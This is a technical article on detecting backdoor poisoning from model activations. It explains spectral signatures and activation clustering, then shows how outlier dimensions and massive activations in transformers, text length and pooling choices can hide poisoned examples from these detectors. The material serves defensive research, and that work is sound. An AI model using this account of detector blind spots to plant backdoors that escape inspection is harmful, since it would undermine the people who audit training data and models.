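# Backdoor detection from activations when outlier dimensions hide the poison: spectral signatures, activation clustering and robust whitening

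## Backdoor poisoning and the two activation-based detectors

A backdoor makes a trained machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. The most direct way to plant a backdoor is backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples containing the trigger to someone else's training data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two detectors from 2018, are designed to find those examples after training. Both use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each training example, and depend on the poison causing the largest differences among them.

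Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, poisoned a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them in the training set. The trained classifier then judged positive reviews to be negative whenever they ended with the signature. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal this fault, because no review in the test set contains the signature. The signature is the trigger, and "negative", the output the attacker wants, is the target label. The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate, which *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label.

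A defender's options depend on whether the user adopts someone else's dataset, hands training to an outside platform or downloads a finished model, three cases that Li and colleagues distinguish. The two detectors address the first case, in which the attacker supplies only data, while the user trains the model and can inspect all of it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the attacker may know the user's architecture and training algorithm but cannot interfere with the training. The user has the suspect data and the model trained on it, but does not know the trigger or the target label and has no verified clean dataset for comparison.

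People who fine-tune language models on public datasets are in the same position. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) inserted 10 crafted examples among 1,000 harmless ones. Of the 12 open-weight models they trained, 11 then showed the attacker's behaviour more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable configuration. The attack needs no trigger, so it is not strictly backdoor poisoning, but it requires no more access than the film-review attack does.

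The important quantity for a detector is the poison fraction ε, the share of the examined examples that are poisoned. Both detectors examine one label at a time, so ε can far exceed the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, shows that if poison makes up a share p of the whole dataset, and the target class made up a share q before the attack, then ε = p/(q + p). CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so an attacker who relabels 10% of all its images fills half of the target class with poison. Tran and colleagues report poison relative to the number of clean images in the target class, so their "5%" means 250 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones, an ε of 4.8%.

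### From activations to a top singular vector

A neural network transforms its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the input's hidden activation at that layer. If the list has d entries, each training example becomes a point in d-dimensional space, and the n examples that share a label form a cloud of points.

The n activations form the rows of a matrix with d columns, and subtracting each column's mean gives the centred matrix M. The covariance matrix, MᵀM/n, has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how much each pair of coordinates varies together. It also determines the variance along any unit vector v, which is the mean squared projection of the centred activations onto v. Singular value decomposition of M gives perpendicular directions, ordered by the variance along each. The top singular vector is the first principal component,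 the direction of greatest variance, and the variance along it is its squared singular value divided by n.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. Nine clean examples all have 0 in the first coordinate; in the second, four have 1, four have −1 and one has 0. A tenth, poisoned example lies at (10, 0). The mean of all ten is (1, 0), so after centring, the clean examples have −1 in the first coordinate and the poisoned one has 9. The variance is 9 along the first axis and 0.8 along the second, so the top singular vector lies along the first axis. The squared projection onto it is 1 for each clean example and 81 for the poisoned one.

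The poison shift, Δ, is the difference between the mean activation of the poisoned examples and the clean mean. A large enough shift stretches the combined cloud of clean and poisoned activations along the line joining the two means. Tran and colleagues named this effect on the covariance a spectral signature.

### Spectral signatures, step by step

The detector of Tran and colleagues turns the calculation into a filter:

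1. Train the network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Pass all training examples of one label through it and record their activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the mean activation of that label.
4. Compute the top singular vector v of the centred matrix.
5. Score each example by the square of its centred activation's projection on v.
6. Discard the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
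7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then retrain from a fresh random start on what remains.

The detector needs a model trained on the suspect data. The trigger alone is enough to predict the target label, so training pushes the network to amplify it. When Tran and colleagues applied the same statistics to the raw pixels, the poisoned images did not stand out.

The number of examples discarded in step 6 is the removal budget. It is 1.5 times the user's upper bound on the number of poisons, which leaves room for clean examples that happen to score high. Since the user does not know which label the attacker chose, the detector removes this many examples from every class. For an assumed 250 poisons in CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The retrained networks still classified about 92 to 93% of ordinary test images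 correctly, as a network trained on clean data does.

The tests used a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with activations from its second-to-last residual unit. In most of the reported runs, a single pass left no poisoned images or only a handful. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The method worked because the poison dominated the top singular direction in this network. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored planes to the bird class, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, and backdoored cars in the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The value was already 1,194 for the birds alone, so ordinary variation among clean images could have dominated that direction instead.

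### Activation clustering, step by step

Chen and colleagues also begin by training on the suspect data. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, because on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using that layer alone gave better detection than using more layers. They then analyse each label separately. Near and far points are hard to distinguish by distance in very high dimensions, so they reduce each activation to ten numbers by independent component analysis, a linear method that seeks components as statistically independent as possible. They run 2-means on the reduced points, which places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

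2-means always returns two clusters, even when the data is clean, so the user needs a test to decide whether one of them is suspect. The most reliable test in the activation clustering paper's experiments, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data and uses it to label the removed examples. The new model gives most examples in a clean cluster their old label, but because it never learned the trigger, it gives most examples in a poisoned cluster the label of the class the attacker took them from. The test treats the cluster as poisoned if fewer of its examples receive their given label than the most common other label.

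Comparing cluster sizes takes less compute because it needs no second training run. Clean classes split roughly in half, 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned classes split almost exactly into poisoned and clean examples. A cluster is therefore suspect if its share of the class is smaller than the largest plausible poison fraction. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points, separated poisoned classes from clean ones less clearly. No clean class scored above 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

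With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering distinguished poisoned digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. It made no mistakes on the film reviews. The negative class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the signature dominated the vocabulary of the smaller one. Clustering also perfectly separated poisoned from clean photographs of traffic signs, where larger shares of the data were poisoned. All these models, including the one for text, were convolutional networks rather than transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models.

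### The assumption in both, and its use today

Tran and colleagues state that their method relies on poisoned and clean examples differing much more than clean examples differ among themselves. Their procedure depends on this assumption at step 4, which uses only the direction of greatest variance. Activation clustering depends on it in the reduction to ten numbers, because common routines for independent component analysis first keep only the ten directions of largest variance. Chen and colleagues offer a reason to expect the assumption to hold. A classifier must learn to distinguish the attacker's source class from the target class, but its training doesn't require it to distinguish members of the same class.

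Both groups tried to break the assumption by merging classes. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into "pets" and hid backdoored cars among them; the detector removed every poisoned image in all eight reported runs. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated the poison with about 99.9% accuracy. However, merging classes only adds variety in what the pictures show, which training under a single label tends to compress. The tests therefore do not add variation that arises inside the network for reasons unrelated to the label, such as variation from outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of a transformer's hidden state whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others.

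*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) still uses the uncorrected score, as part of a defence for federated learning, where many clients train one shared model without pooling their data. Each client projects its activations onto the top singular vector of each class and flags examples more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. It also flags the smaller of two k-means clusters. Examples flagged by either method go on to the next stage of the defence. The models are image classifiers, and the procedure does not rescale their activations. It also does not square the projection. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, the poisoned examples may fall below the mean, where the cut-off as written would miss them.

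Tamang keeps the squared score and chose the 2018 versions of both detectors because they remain the usual reference defences. On CIFAR-10, with a small residual network, the quality of the spectral ranking fell as the poison grew. Tamang measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example outranks a random clean one, so that 0.5 is chance:

| Poison in the whole dataset | Poison fraction ε in the target class | AUROC of the spectral score |
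|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 |

In the last case, the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images, but activation clustering flagged nothing, probably because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of its class. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the geometry suggests a reason. When half of a class is poison, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned centres, and squared distances from it are about the same for both groups. A ranking can fail this way without an outlier dimension, so a user who gets a useless ranking should rule out this cause before suspecting one.

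Evidence from language models is thinner and less encouraging. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) adapts both detectors to models that write code, but cautions that a backdoor's signal in these models may not lie along a single direction. In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), clustering the internal representations of code-completion transformers failed to separate 20 poisoned files from 80,000 clean ones. The poison fraction was much smaller than in any of the image experiments, so the failure cannot be attributed to the architecture alone. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests CUBE, a related method that clusters hidden states, on Llama-2-7B with a poison ratio of 10%. On one question-answering dataset, CUBE caught every poisoned example, but its reported scores imply that about two thirds of the examples it flagged were clean.

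Whitening is a linear rescaling meant to give the clean activations variance one in every direction. After whitening, directions in which clean examples spread widely no longer hide a poison shift. SPECTRE, a detector from 2021, estimates such a rescaling from the contaminated data, but neither Tamang nor Wehbi and colleagues apply it.

Multiplying the second coordinate of the ten invented points by five leaves the poisoned point where it was but raises the variance along the second axis from 0.8 to 20. The variance along the first axis is only 9, so the top singular vector now lies along the second. Eight clean examples then score 25, and the poisoned one scores 0. The same failure could occur in a real model if something harmless varies more than the poison.

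## Which outlier dimensions reach the detector

In the invented example above, one harmless coordinate with a large spread was enough to hide the poison. Trained transformers contain coordinates whose values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than their neighbours', but many of these don't interfere with a detector because their values are nearly the same in every example. Whether they interfere depends on the type of outlier and on how the user reduces a text's activations to a single vector.

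The image classifiers in the 2018 experiments produce one list of d numbers per image. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of d numbers, called the hidden state, for every token at every layer. For a text of 100 tokens and a model with d = 4,096, that makes about 410,000 numbers per layer, but the detector takes only one row of 4,096 per text.

### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and anisotropy

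*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of some 40,000 activations qualified, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had massive activations at the first token only. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest value reached 7,100, and massive activations also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

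An outlier dimension, by contrast, is large at nearly every token. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found two in BERT-base, an early transformer with 768 dimensions that reads text in both directions. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions. The models also depend on these dimensions. Disabling the two in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, raised its prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, whereas disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.00.

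A model can have outlier dimensions and massive activations in different coordinates. Sun and colleagues applied an older definition of outlier dimensions to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 of them, respectively. None of them held massive activations.

Anisotropy is the concentration of activations in a few directions. Researchers often measure it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens, which is close to 0 when the states point in all directions equally. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, broke this average down by coordinate in four transformers and found that one to three "rogue dimensions" accounted for most of it. In one late layer of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of that. In these models, anisotropy therefore comes mostly from outlier dimensions.

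### How they arise, and which models lack them

Massive activations seem to serve the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on other tokens with weights that add up to one. When no other token is relevant, most of the weight goes to the tokens with massive activations. Sun and colleagues set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, and the model's predictions collapsed. Setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, so the model depends on the values but not on their variation. The group also trained a GPT-2 model with explicit bias vectors in the attention mechanism, which made massive activations unnecessary. This remedy may not carry over, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found it ineffective in some other cases.

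Kovaleva and colleagues attribute BERT's outlier dimensions to layer normalisation, which standardises the coordinates of each token's hidden state, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Both the scaling factor and the bias are unusually large in the outlier dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of these coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how often the token occurred in the pre-training data. They also found two outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, whose accuracy on a 100-class image task fell from 92.5% to 84.9% without them, but none in a protein transformer or an audio transformer. Outlier dimensions are therefore not limited to text models, but this evidence does not cover the small convolutional networks on which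 most detectors have been tested.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes two opposing effects on the large coordinates during training. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, amplifies small but persistent gradients and so keeps these coordinates growing, while weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, limits their growth. In the paper's experiments, the peak size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the peak. Which coordinates grow largest depends on the random start. Three copies of the model Pythia-410m, trained with different random seeds, had none of their three largest coordinates in common, although within each run these coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A user therefore has to measure the large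 coordinates on each checkpoint, because the architecture alone doesn't determine them.

Some models don't have these outliers. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, but did find them in both sizes of LLaMA-3.2 they tested. McClendon and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2025), who replaced Adam with another optimiser and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers. At the other extreme, some activations in Gemma-3 exceed the largest number float16 can hold, about 65,500. Extracting activations from such a model in float16 may therefore produce infinite values, which make it impossible to compute a covariance.

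### Centring removes whatever is constant

If a coordinate equals 2,557 in every example, centring sets it to 0, so it adds nothing to the covariance matrix. Only variation between examples can distort the results of a detector that uses the covariance, so a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 20 can distort them more than one fixed at 10,000. Constant coordinates don't affect activation clustering either, because adding the same number to a coordinate of every point doesn't change the distances between points.

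Timkey and van Schijndel make the corresponding distinction for cosine similarity, which a large constant pushes towards 1 without changing which tokens are most alike. To test centring alone, they compared the similarity of word representations with human similarity judgements before and after subtracting the mean. Agreement improved substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance as well as a large mean. High anisotropy may come entirely from the mean, so a user can't tell from that figure alone whether outlier dimensions will affect a detector.

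Massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their own size. Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. That is only 5.5% of the mean, but the ordinary activations they sampled had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. The second massive activation averaged −1,507, with a standard deviation of 83. If every other coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.6, their variances would sum to about 1,500, compared with about 26,800 for the two massive ones. After centring, those two would still hold 95% of the variance between texts at the token where they occur.

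### First token, last token or mean

A common way to reduce a text to one row is to keep the hidden state of a single token. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If every input begins with the same beginning-of-text marker, the first token's hidden state is identical in all examples, so centring turns it into zeros and leaves neither outliers nor poison to detect. Without a marker, the first hidden state depends only on the first word, so a later trigger cannot affect it, while the massive activations vary from word to word. This variation probably explains the standard deviation of 141, because Owen and colleagues note that the original analysis left the marker out by default. In BERT, the first token is a special one whose hidden state draws on the whole text, so it can carry a poison shift.

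The last token is the natural choice in a decoder because only it can attend to the whole text. It usually has no massive activations, but punctuation can be an exception. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop has massive activations, and in a one-sentence prompt it may also be the last token. If a dataset mixes such prompts with others that end in a question mark, the first group would have values in the hundreds or thousands and the second would have ordinary values. The top singular vector would then separate the examples by their punctuation. A template that ends every input with the same ordinary word avoids this. It should also make the outlier dimensions present at every token vary less across inputs, to the extent that their size depends on the token's frequency.

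Averaging over all tokens looks safer because it dilutes any single value. The dilution, however, depends on the length of the text. Suppose that one coordinate has the value 1,000 at the first token of every text and about 0 at all other tokens. The average over n tokens is then 1,000/n:

| Length of the text | Value after averaging | Score after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 20 | 116 |
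| 74 tokens | 13.5 | 18 |
| 108 tokens | 9.3 | 0 |
| 200 tokens | 5 | 18 |

The scores in the last column assume lengths spread evenly between 50 and 200 tokens, which gives the outlier coordinate a mean of 9.2 and a variance of 14.6. An ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.6 per token has a variance of at most 0.36 after averaging. Unless the ordinary coordinates are strongly correlated, the top singular vector lies along the outlier coordinate, and the detector ranks texts by their length. Texts shorter than 74 tokens, 16% of the data, get the highest scores, so a detector that discards less than 16% of the data removes only short texts. A five-token trigger would have little effect, since adding it to a 100-token text lowers this coordinate only from 10 to 9.5.

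In this example, the value at the first token was constant, so centring at that token would have removed it. Averaging over tokens before centring made the result depend on text length. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this, as does cutting all texts to the same length. Neither fully solves the problem in models such as Mixtral-8x7B, which also have massive activations at punctuation and common words, so the average depends on how many of these tokens a text contains.

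### Before or after normalisation

GPT-2, LLaMA and similar models normalise the hidden state before using it in each computation but pass it from layer to layer unnormalised. The user can extract either version. LLaMA's variant divides each token's hidden state by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate. With the two massive values reported for LLaMA2-7B, this divisor is about 46, so normalisation reduces 2,557 to about 55. In an average over 50 to 200 tokens, the unnormalised value contributes 51 to 13 to its coordinate, and the normalised value contributes 1.1 to 0.3. This reduction requires normalising each token before taking the average. Normalisation may also remove most of the variation at the first token itself. Both massive values vary by 5.5% of their means, which is consistent with their rising and falling together, and dividing by their common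 scale would cancel such a change.

Normalisation can also create outliers. Each BERT layer ends with normalisation, so the hidden states that a user extracts already include the effects of its large scaling factors and biases. Centring removes the bias, which adds the same number to every example, but not the effect of the scaling factor, which multiplies the differences between examples. A factor of 5 therefore multiplies the variance of its coordinate by 25, even after centring. Kovaleva and colleagues found that scaling factors and biases both contribute to the outliers of BERT-base, in proportions that change from layer to layer. Learned scaling factors in decoders affect variance in the same way, but a user can avoid this by taking the normalised values before the model multiplies them.

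### Layer, and how much variance a few directions hold

Massive activations appear early and fade late. In LLaMA2-7B they arise in the second layer and stay almost unchanged until layer 30 of 32. The effect on the variance can be drastic. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many principal components it takes to explain a given share of the variance among hidden states. For several models, one component explained 90% of it in the middle layer:

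| Model | Components for 50%, middle layer | Components for 90%, middle layer | Components for 90%, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 794 | 611 |
| BERT-Base | 100 | 451 | 446 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The final layer is much safer than earlier layers in Pythia and Qwen, but hardly safer in GPT-2-Small. The GPT-2-Small result is consistent with the high-variance rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found there.

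Variance can be much more concentrated in a model's middle layers than in its last layer. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the last layer unless otherwise stated. The largest dimension held about 9% of the total variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the five largest together held about 19% (4% to 31%). An even spread over 4,096 coordinates would give each 0.02%. In the middle layers, the variance of all eight models lay in essentially one direction.

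That last result conflicts with the table, where Llama-3.1-8B needs 240 components for half of its mid-layer variance. The most likely explanation is the choice of tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the tokens of each prompt, whereas Li and Subramani used only the positions of selected words. Llama's tokeniser normally puts a beginning-of-text marker before the first word, so a sample of words misses the position with the largest values. The tokenisers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no such marker, so the first word of a sentence occupies that position. The highest values Li and Subramani recorded were 30 to 40 for Llama and about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table does not establish that Llama models lack massive activations.

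Whether an outlier dimension reaches the detector can depend on which tokens the sample includes. If a coordinate has the value 1,000 on one token in 100 and 0 on the others, its variance over all tokens is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. By comparison, 4,096 ordinary coordinates with standard deviations of 0.6 have a total variance of about 1,500. In a sample that leaves out the tokens with the large value, the outlier coordinate has zero variance.

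Both studies measured variance between tokens, while a detector works with variance between examples, after the user has chosen a single token or an average. Their percentages therefore show where outlier dimensions could cause problems, but not what share of the variance in a detector's input they will account for. In the same model, outlier dimensions can be harmless at the last token of the last layer but make a detector useless when the user averages the tokens of a middle layer. The severity depends on the combination of model, layer and pooling, so a user has to measure it on the matrix that goes into the detector.

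### Grouping examples that have no class label

When a transformer is fine-tuned to classify texts, both detectors can still analyze each label's examples separately. When the model generates text, there are no classes to group examples by, because the desired output is itself a text. The simplest option is to put all examples into one matrix, but this weakens detection in two ways.

It lowers the poison fraction to the poison's share of the whole dataset. That share was only 0.025% in the code-completion experiment described earlier, which had no label that could have raised the poison fraction.

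Pooling also raises the clean variance, which then includes differences between kinds of text. If two groups make up shares π and 1 − π of the data and their means are a distance D apart, the variance along the line between the means grows by π(1 − π)D². Two equally common topics whose means are 4 apart add 4 to the variance, while poison that makes up 1% of the data needs a shift of about 20 to add as much. Instruction datasets mix translation, arithmetic, conversation and code, in several languages and at very different lengths, so the direction of greatest variance may reflect the type of task even in a model without outlier dimensions.

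A user can build substitute groups from the task, language, source or length of the text. Such groups reduce the clean variance even when they are unrelated to the attack. If the poison is spread evenly over them, each group has the same poison fraction as the whole dataset, but the differences between groups no longer enter the covariance. Grouping by length also narrows the range of the averaged value, 1,000/n, in the example above, which runs only from 20 to 17 for texts of 50 to 60 tokens. However, each group has fewer examples, and with 4,096 coordinates, a few hundred texts give only a rough estimate of the covariance.

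## When a detector finds an outlier dimension instead of the poison

Whether an outlier dimension hides the poison depends on the poison fraction ε, the length of the poison shift Δ and the largest variance among the clean examples. The formula for the covariance of the mixed group relates these quantities and gives the minimum length of Δ at which the detector can find the poison.

### What poison adds to the covariance

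Suppose that a share 1 − ε of the examined examples is clean, with mean μ, and a share ε is poisoned, with mean μ + Δ. The mean of the whole group is then μ + εΔ. After centring, the clean examples lie around −εΔ and the poisoned ones around (1 − ε)Δ. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the square of its offset from zero. The weighted squares add up to (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε). The covariance of the mixture is therefore

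Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

Tran and colleagues derive this formula in the proof of their main lemma. The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the line joining the two means and none perpendicular to it. For the ten invented points in the introduction, ε was 0.1 and the shift Δ had length 10, so the term equals 0.09 × 100 = 9, the variance found there along the first axis.

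When poison is rare, the variance it adds is nearly proportional to the poisoned fraction ε and grows with the square of the shift. Halving the number of poisoned examples therefore reduces the added variance about as much as shortening the shift by 30%.

The factor ε(1 − ε) is largest at ε = 0.5, so the top singular vector aligns most easily with the poison when half of the class is poisoned. The ranking can still fail at that fraction, as it did in Tamang's experiment. The poison's squared offset from the common mean is about 100 times that of the clean examples at ε = 9%, 4 times at 33%, and equal to it at 50%. This matches the steady decline in ranking quality across those three fractions.

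### When the top direction is guaranteed to find the poison

Tran and colleagues call the two groups spectrally separable if some cut-off along the top direction leaves less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples short of it. A detector that removes the highest scores then catches nearly all the poison. For ε below one half, they give a sufficient condition:

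|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the clean examples, and of the poisoned ones, in every direction.

The proof starts from the variance along the top direction, which is at least as large as the variance along Δ, and so at least ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². Variation within the two groups contributes at most σ² to the variance along the top direction, so the shift must contribute the rest. Under the condition above, the squared component of Δ along the top direction is therefore at least two thirds of |Δ|². Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the share of examples far from their mean when the variance is known, then limits how much the two groups can overlap along that direction.

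Because σ² must bound the variance in every direction, one outlier dimension raises the minimum shift the condition requires, even for shifts perpendicular to that dimension. With all variances equal to 1 and ε = 0.02, the condition requires a shift of at least 17.3. If one coordinate's variance rises to 400, the minimum becomes 346, even though the poison may lie in a coordinate whose variance is still 1.

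Shorter shifts may still be detectable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. Their version for finite datasets replaces 6 with 10 and requires on the order of d log(n)/ε examples. With 768 coordinates, 5,000 examples and ε = 0.02, that expression is about 330,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The guarantee is therefore of little use for classes of ordinary size, and a direct calculation is more informative.

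### An example with 768 coordinates

In a hypothetical dataset, 5,000 examples share a label and 100 of them are poisoned, so ε = 0.02. Their activations have 768 uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates, all with variance 1 except for one outlier dimension with variance 400. The poisoned examples have the same variances, but their mean is shifted by 6 along one of the coordinates with variance 1.

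Anyone who knew which coordinate to look at could separate the groups almost perfectly. A cut-off at 3, halfway between the means, would misclassify only about 7 of the 5,000 examples.

The detector, however, compares variances. The poison raises the variance along its coordinate to 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 36 = 1.71, while the outlier dimension has a variance of 400. The top singular vector therefore lies almost exactly along the outlier dimension, where clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution, so ranking examples by their score along it is no better than chance. Removing 150 examples, or 3% of the data, catches about 3 of the 100 poisoned examples and discards about 147 clean ones. That leaves 97 poisoned examples among 4,850, which is still 2%.

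The poison direction would have the largest variance only if ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² exceeded 399, which requires a shift of about 143. A shift of 100 would put the poisoned examples 100 standard deviations from the clean ones along the poison coordinate, but it would raise the variance there only to 197, and the detector would still miss the poison.

If the outlier dimension also had a variance of 1, the poison direction would have the largest true variance, 1.71. But the user can only estimate variances, and chance makes some directions look more variable than they are. According to standard results from random matrix theory, the largest variance measured in pure noise of this size would be about 1.94. The poison direction would measure about 2.08, only slightly more. A shift shorter than about 4.5 would not stand out from the noise even without an outlier dimension.

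### Why 2-means has the same problem

2-means is meant to find the split that most reduces the variance within clusters. If a normally distributed direction has variance λ, splitting the data at the mean along that direction gives two halves whose means are each √(2λ/π) from the overall mean. This reduces the within-cluster variance by 2λ/π, or about 0.64λ. Separating the poison from the clean examples reduces it by ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², the same amount that the shift adds to the covariance.

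In the example, splitting the data in half along the outlier dimension gains 255, while separating the poison gains 0.71. Separating the poison would gain more only if the shift were longer than about 114.

Without the outlier dimension, isolating the poison is still not the best split at a shift of 6. It gains 0.71, against 0.64 for the alternative, but 2-means can gain 0.83 by cutting through the clean examples along the poison's coordinate. This cut, about 0.4 above the clean mean, puts all the poison into one cluster with about a third of the clean examples. Isolating the poison becomes the best split only when the shift reaches about 6.7. Because 2-means can settle on a split that is not the best, some starting points may isolate the poison at a shift of 6, but a routine that tries several starts and keeps the one with the smallest within-cluster variance would reject that result.

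Rare poison makes this harder. With all clean variances equal to 1, the shift has to be at least 2.7 when the poison fraction ε is 10%, 8 when it is 1% and 25 when it is 0.1%. The required shift may be larger, because these values don't account for cuts that mix poison with clean examples.

A user may not notice the failure. Splitting a class in half along an outlier dimension produces two clusters of equal size. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes usually split this way, so the size test would pass the class as clean. Exclusionary reclassification would probably pass it too, since each cluster holds about 50 poisons among 2,500 examples and a new model should give most of those examples their existing label. An outlier dimension with two typical values causes a false alarm instead. If it is large only in the tenth of the prompts that end in a full stop, 2-means returns a small cluster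 of harmless prompts, and the size test flags it.

Independent component analysis, which Chen and colleagues apply before clustering, may reduce the problem. Common routines first reduce the data to the directions of largest variance, here ten, then rescale each to variance one and rotate the result. Rotation doesn't change distances, so any benefit to 2-means must come from the choice of directions and the rescaling. In the example, the poison direction has the second-largest variance, so it is kept. After rescaling, splitting the data along the outlier dimension lowers the 2-means objective by only 0.64 instead of 255.

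The rescaling also shrinks the poison shift, because the shift is part of the variance that the routine sets to one. Separating the poison then gains 0.71/1.71, or 0.41, which is still less than 0.64. To reach 0.64, the shift would have to be at least 9.5, compared with 114 without rescaling. This lower threshold may be why Chen and colleagues got better results from independent component analysis than from principal component analysis. The rescaling cannot help if ten other directions vary more than the poison direction, because the routine then discards the poison direction before rescaling.

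### Why the original image experiments worked

The image classifiers of Tran and colleagues had no clean direction that dwarfed the others. Besides the largest singular values given earlier, they reported the second and third:

| Examples | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and backdoored planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
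| Cats and backdoored cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

Among clean birds, the variance along the top direction was only 14% larger than along the next one. After the attack, the second and third largest variances were close to the two largest in the clean class. The poison had evidently added a new direction with more variance than the existing ones.

The same measurements give a rough length for the shift. Adding poison moved the bird class mean by 6.2 and the cat class mean by 7.3, and these distances equal ε|Δ|. If 500 poisoned images joined 5,000 clean ones, as in the score plots that Tran and colleagues published, the shifts were about 68 and 81 long. They would have added variances of about 384 and 539, which exceed the largest clean variances of 285 and 207, even though the shifts were shorter than the 137 and 117 that the sufficient condition requires.

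The margin was not large, since the poison direction would have lost its lead at about 230 poisons if the shift in the bird class had stayed at 68 as the number of poisons fell. This is only an estimate, but it is consistent with the reported results. The run that left 57 poisons undetected also targeted birds and used 250 poisons, while no run of the main network with 500 poisons left more than seven. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the detector worked with 500 poisons and failed with 250 in a single-pixel attack on a similar image classifier.

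No clean direction in the merged "pets" class was strong enough to hide the backdoored cars either. Tran and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, labelling backdoored pets as cars, and the detector left at most six poisoned images.

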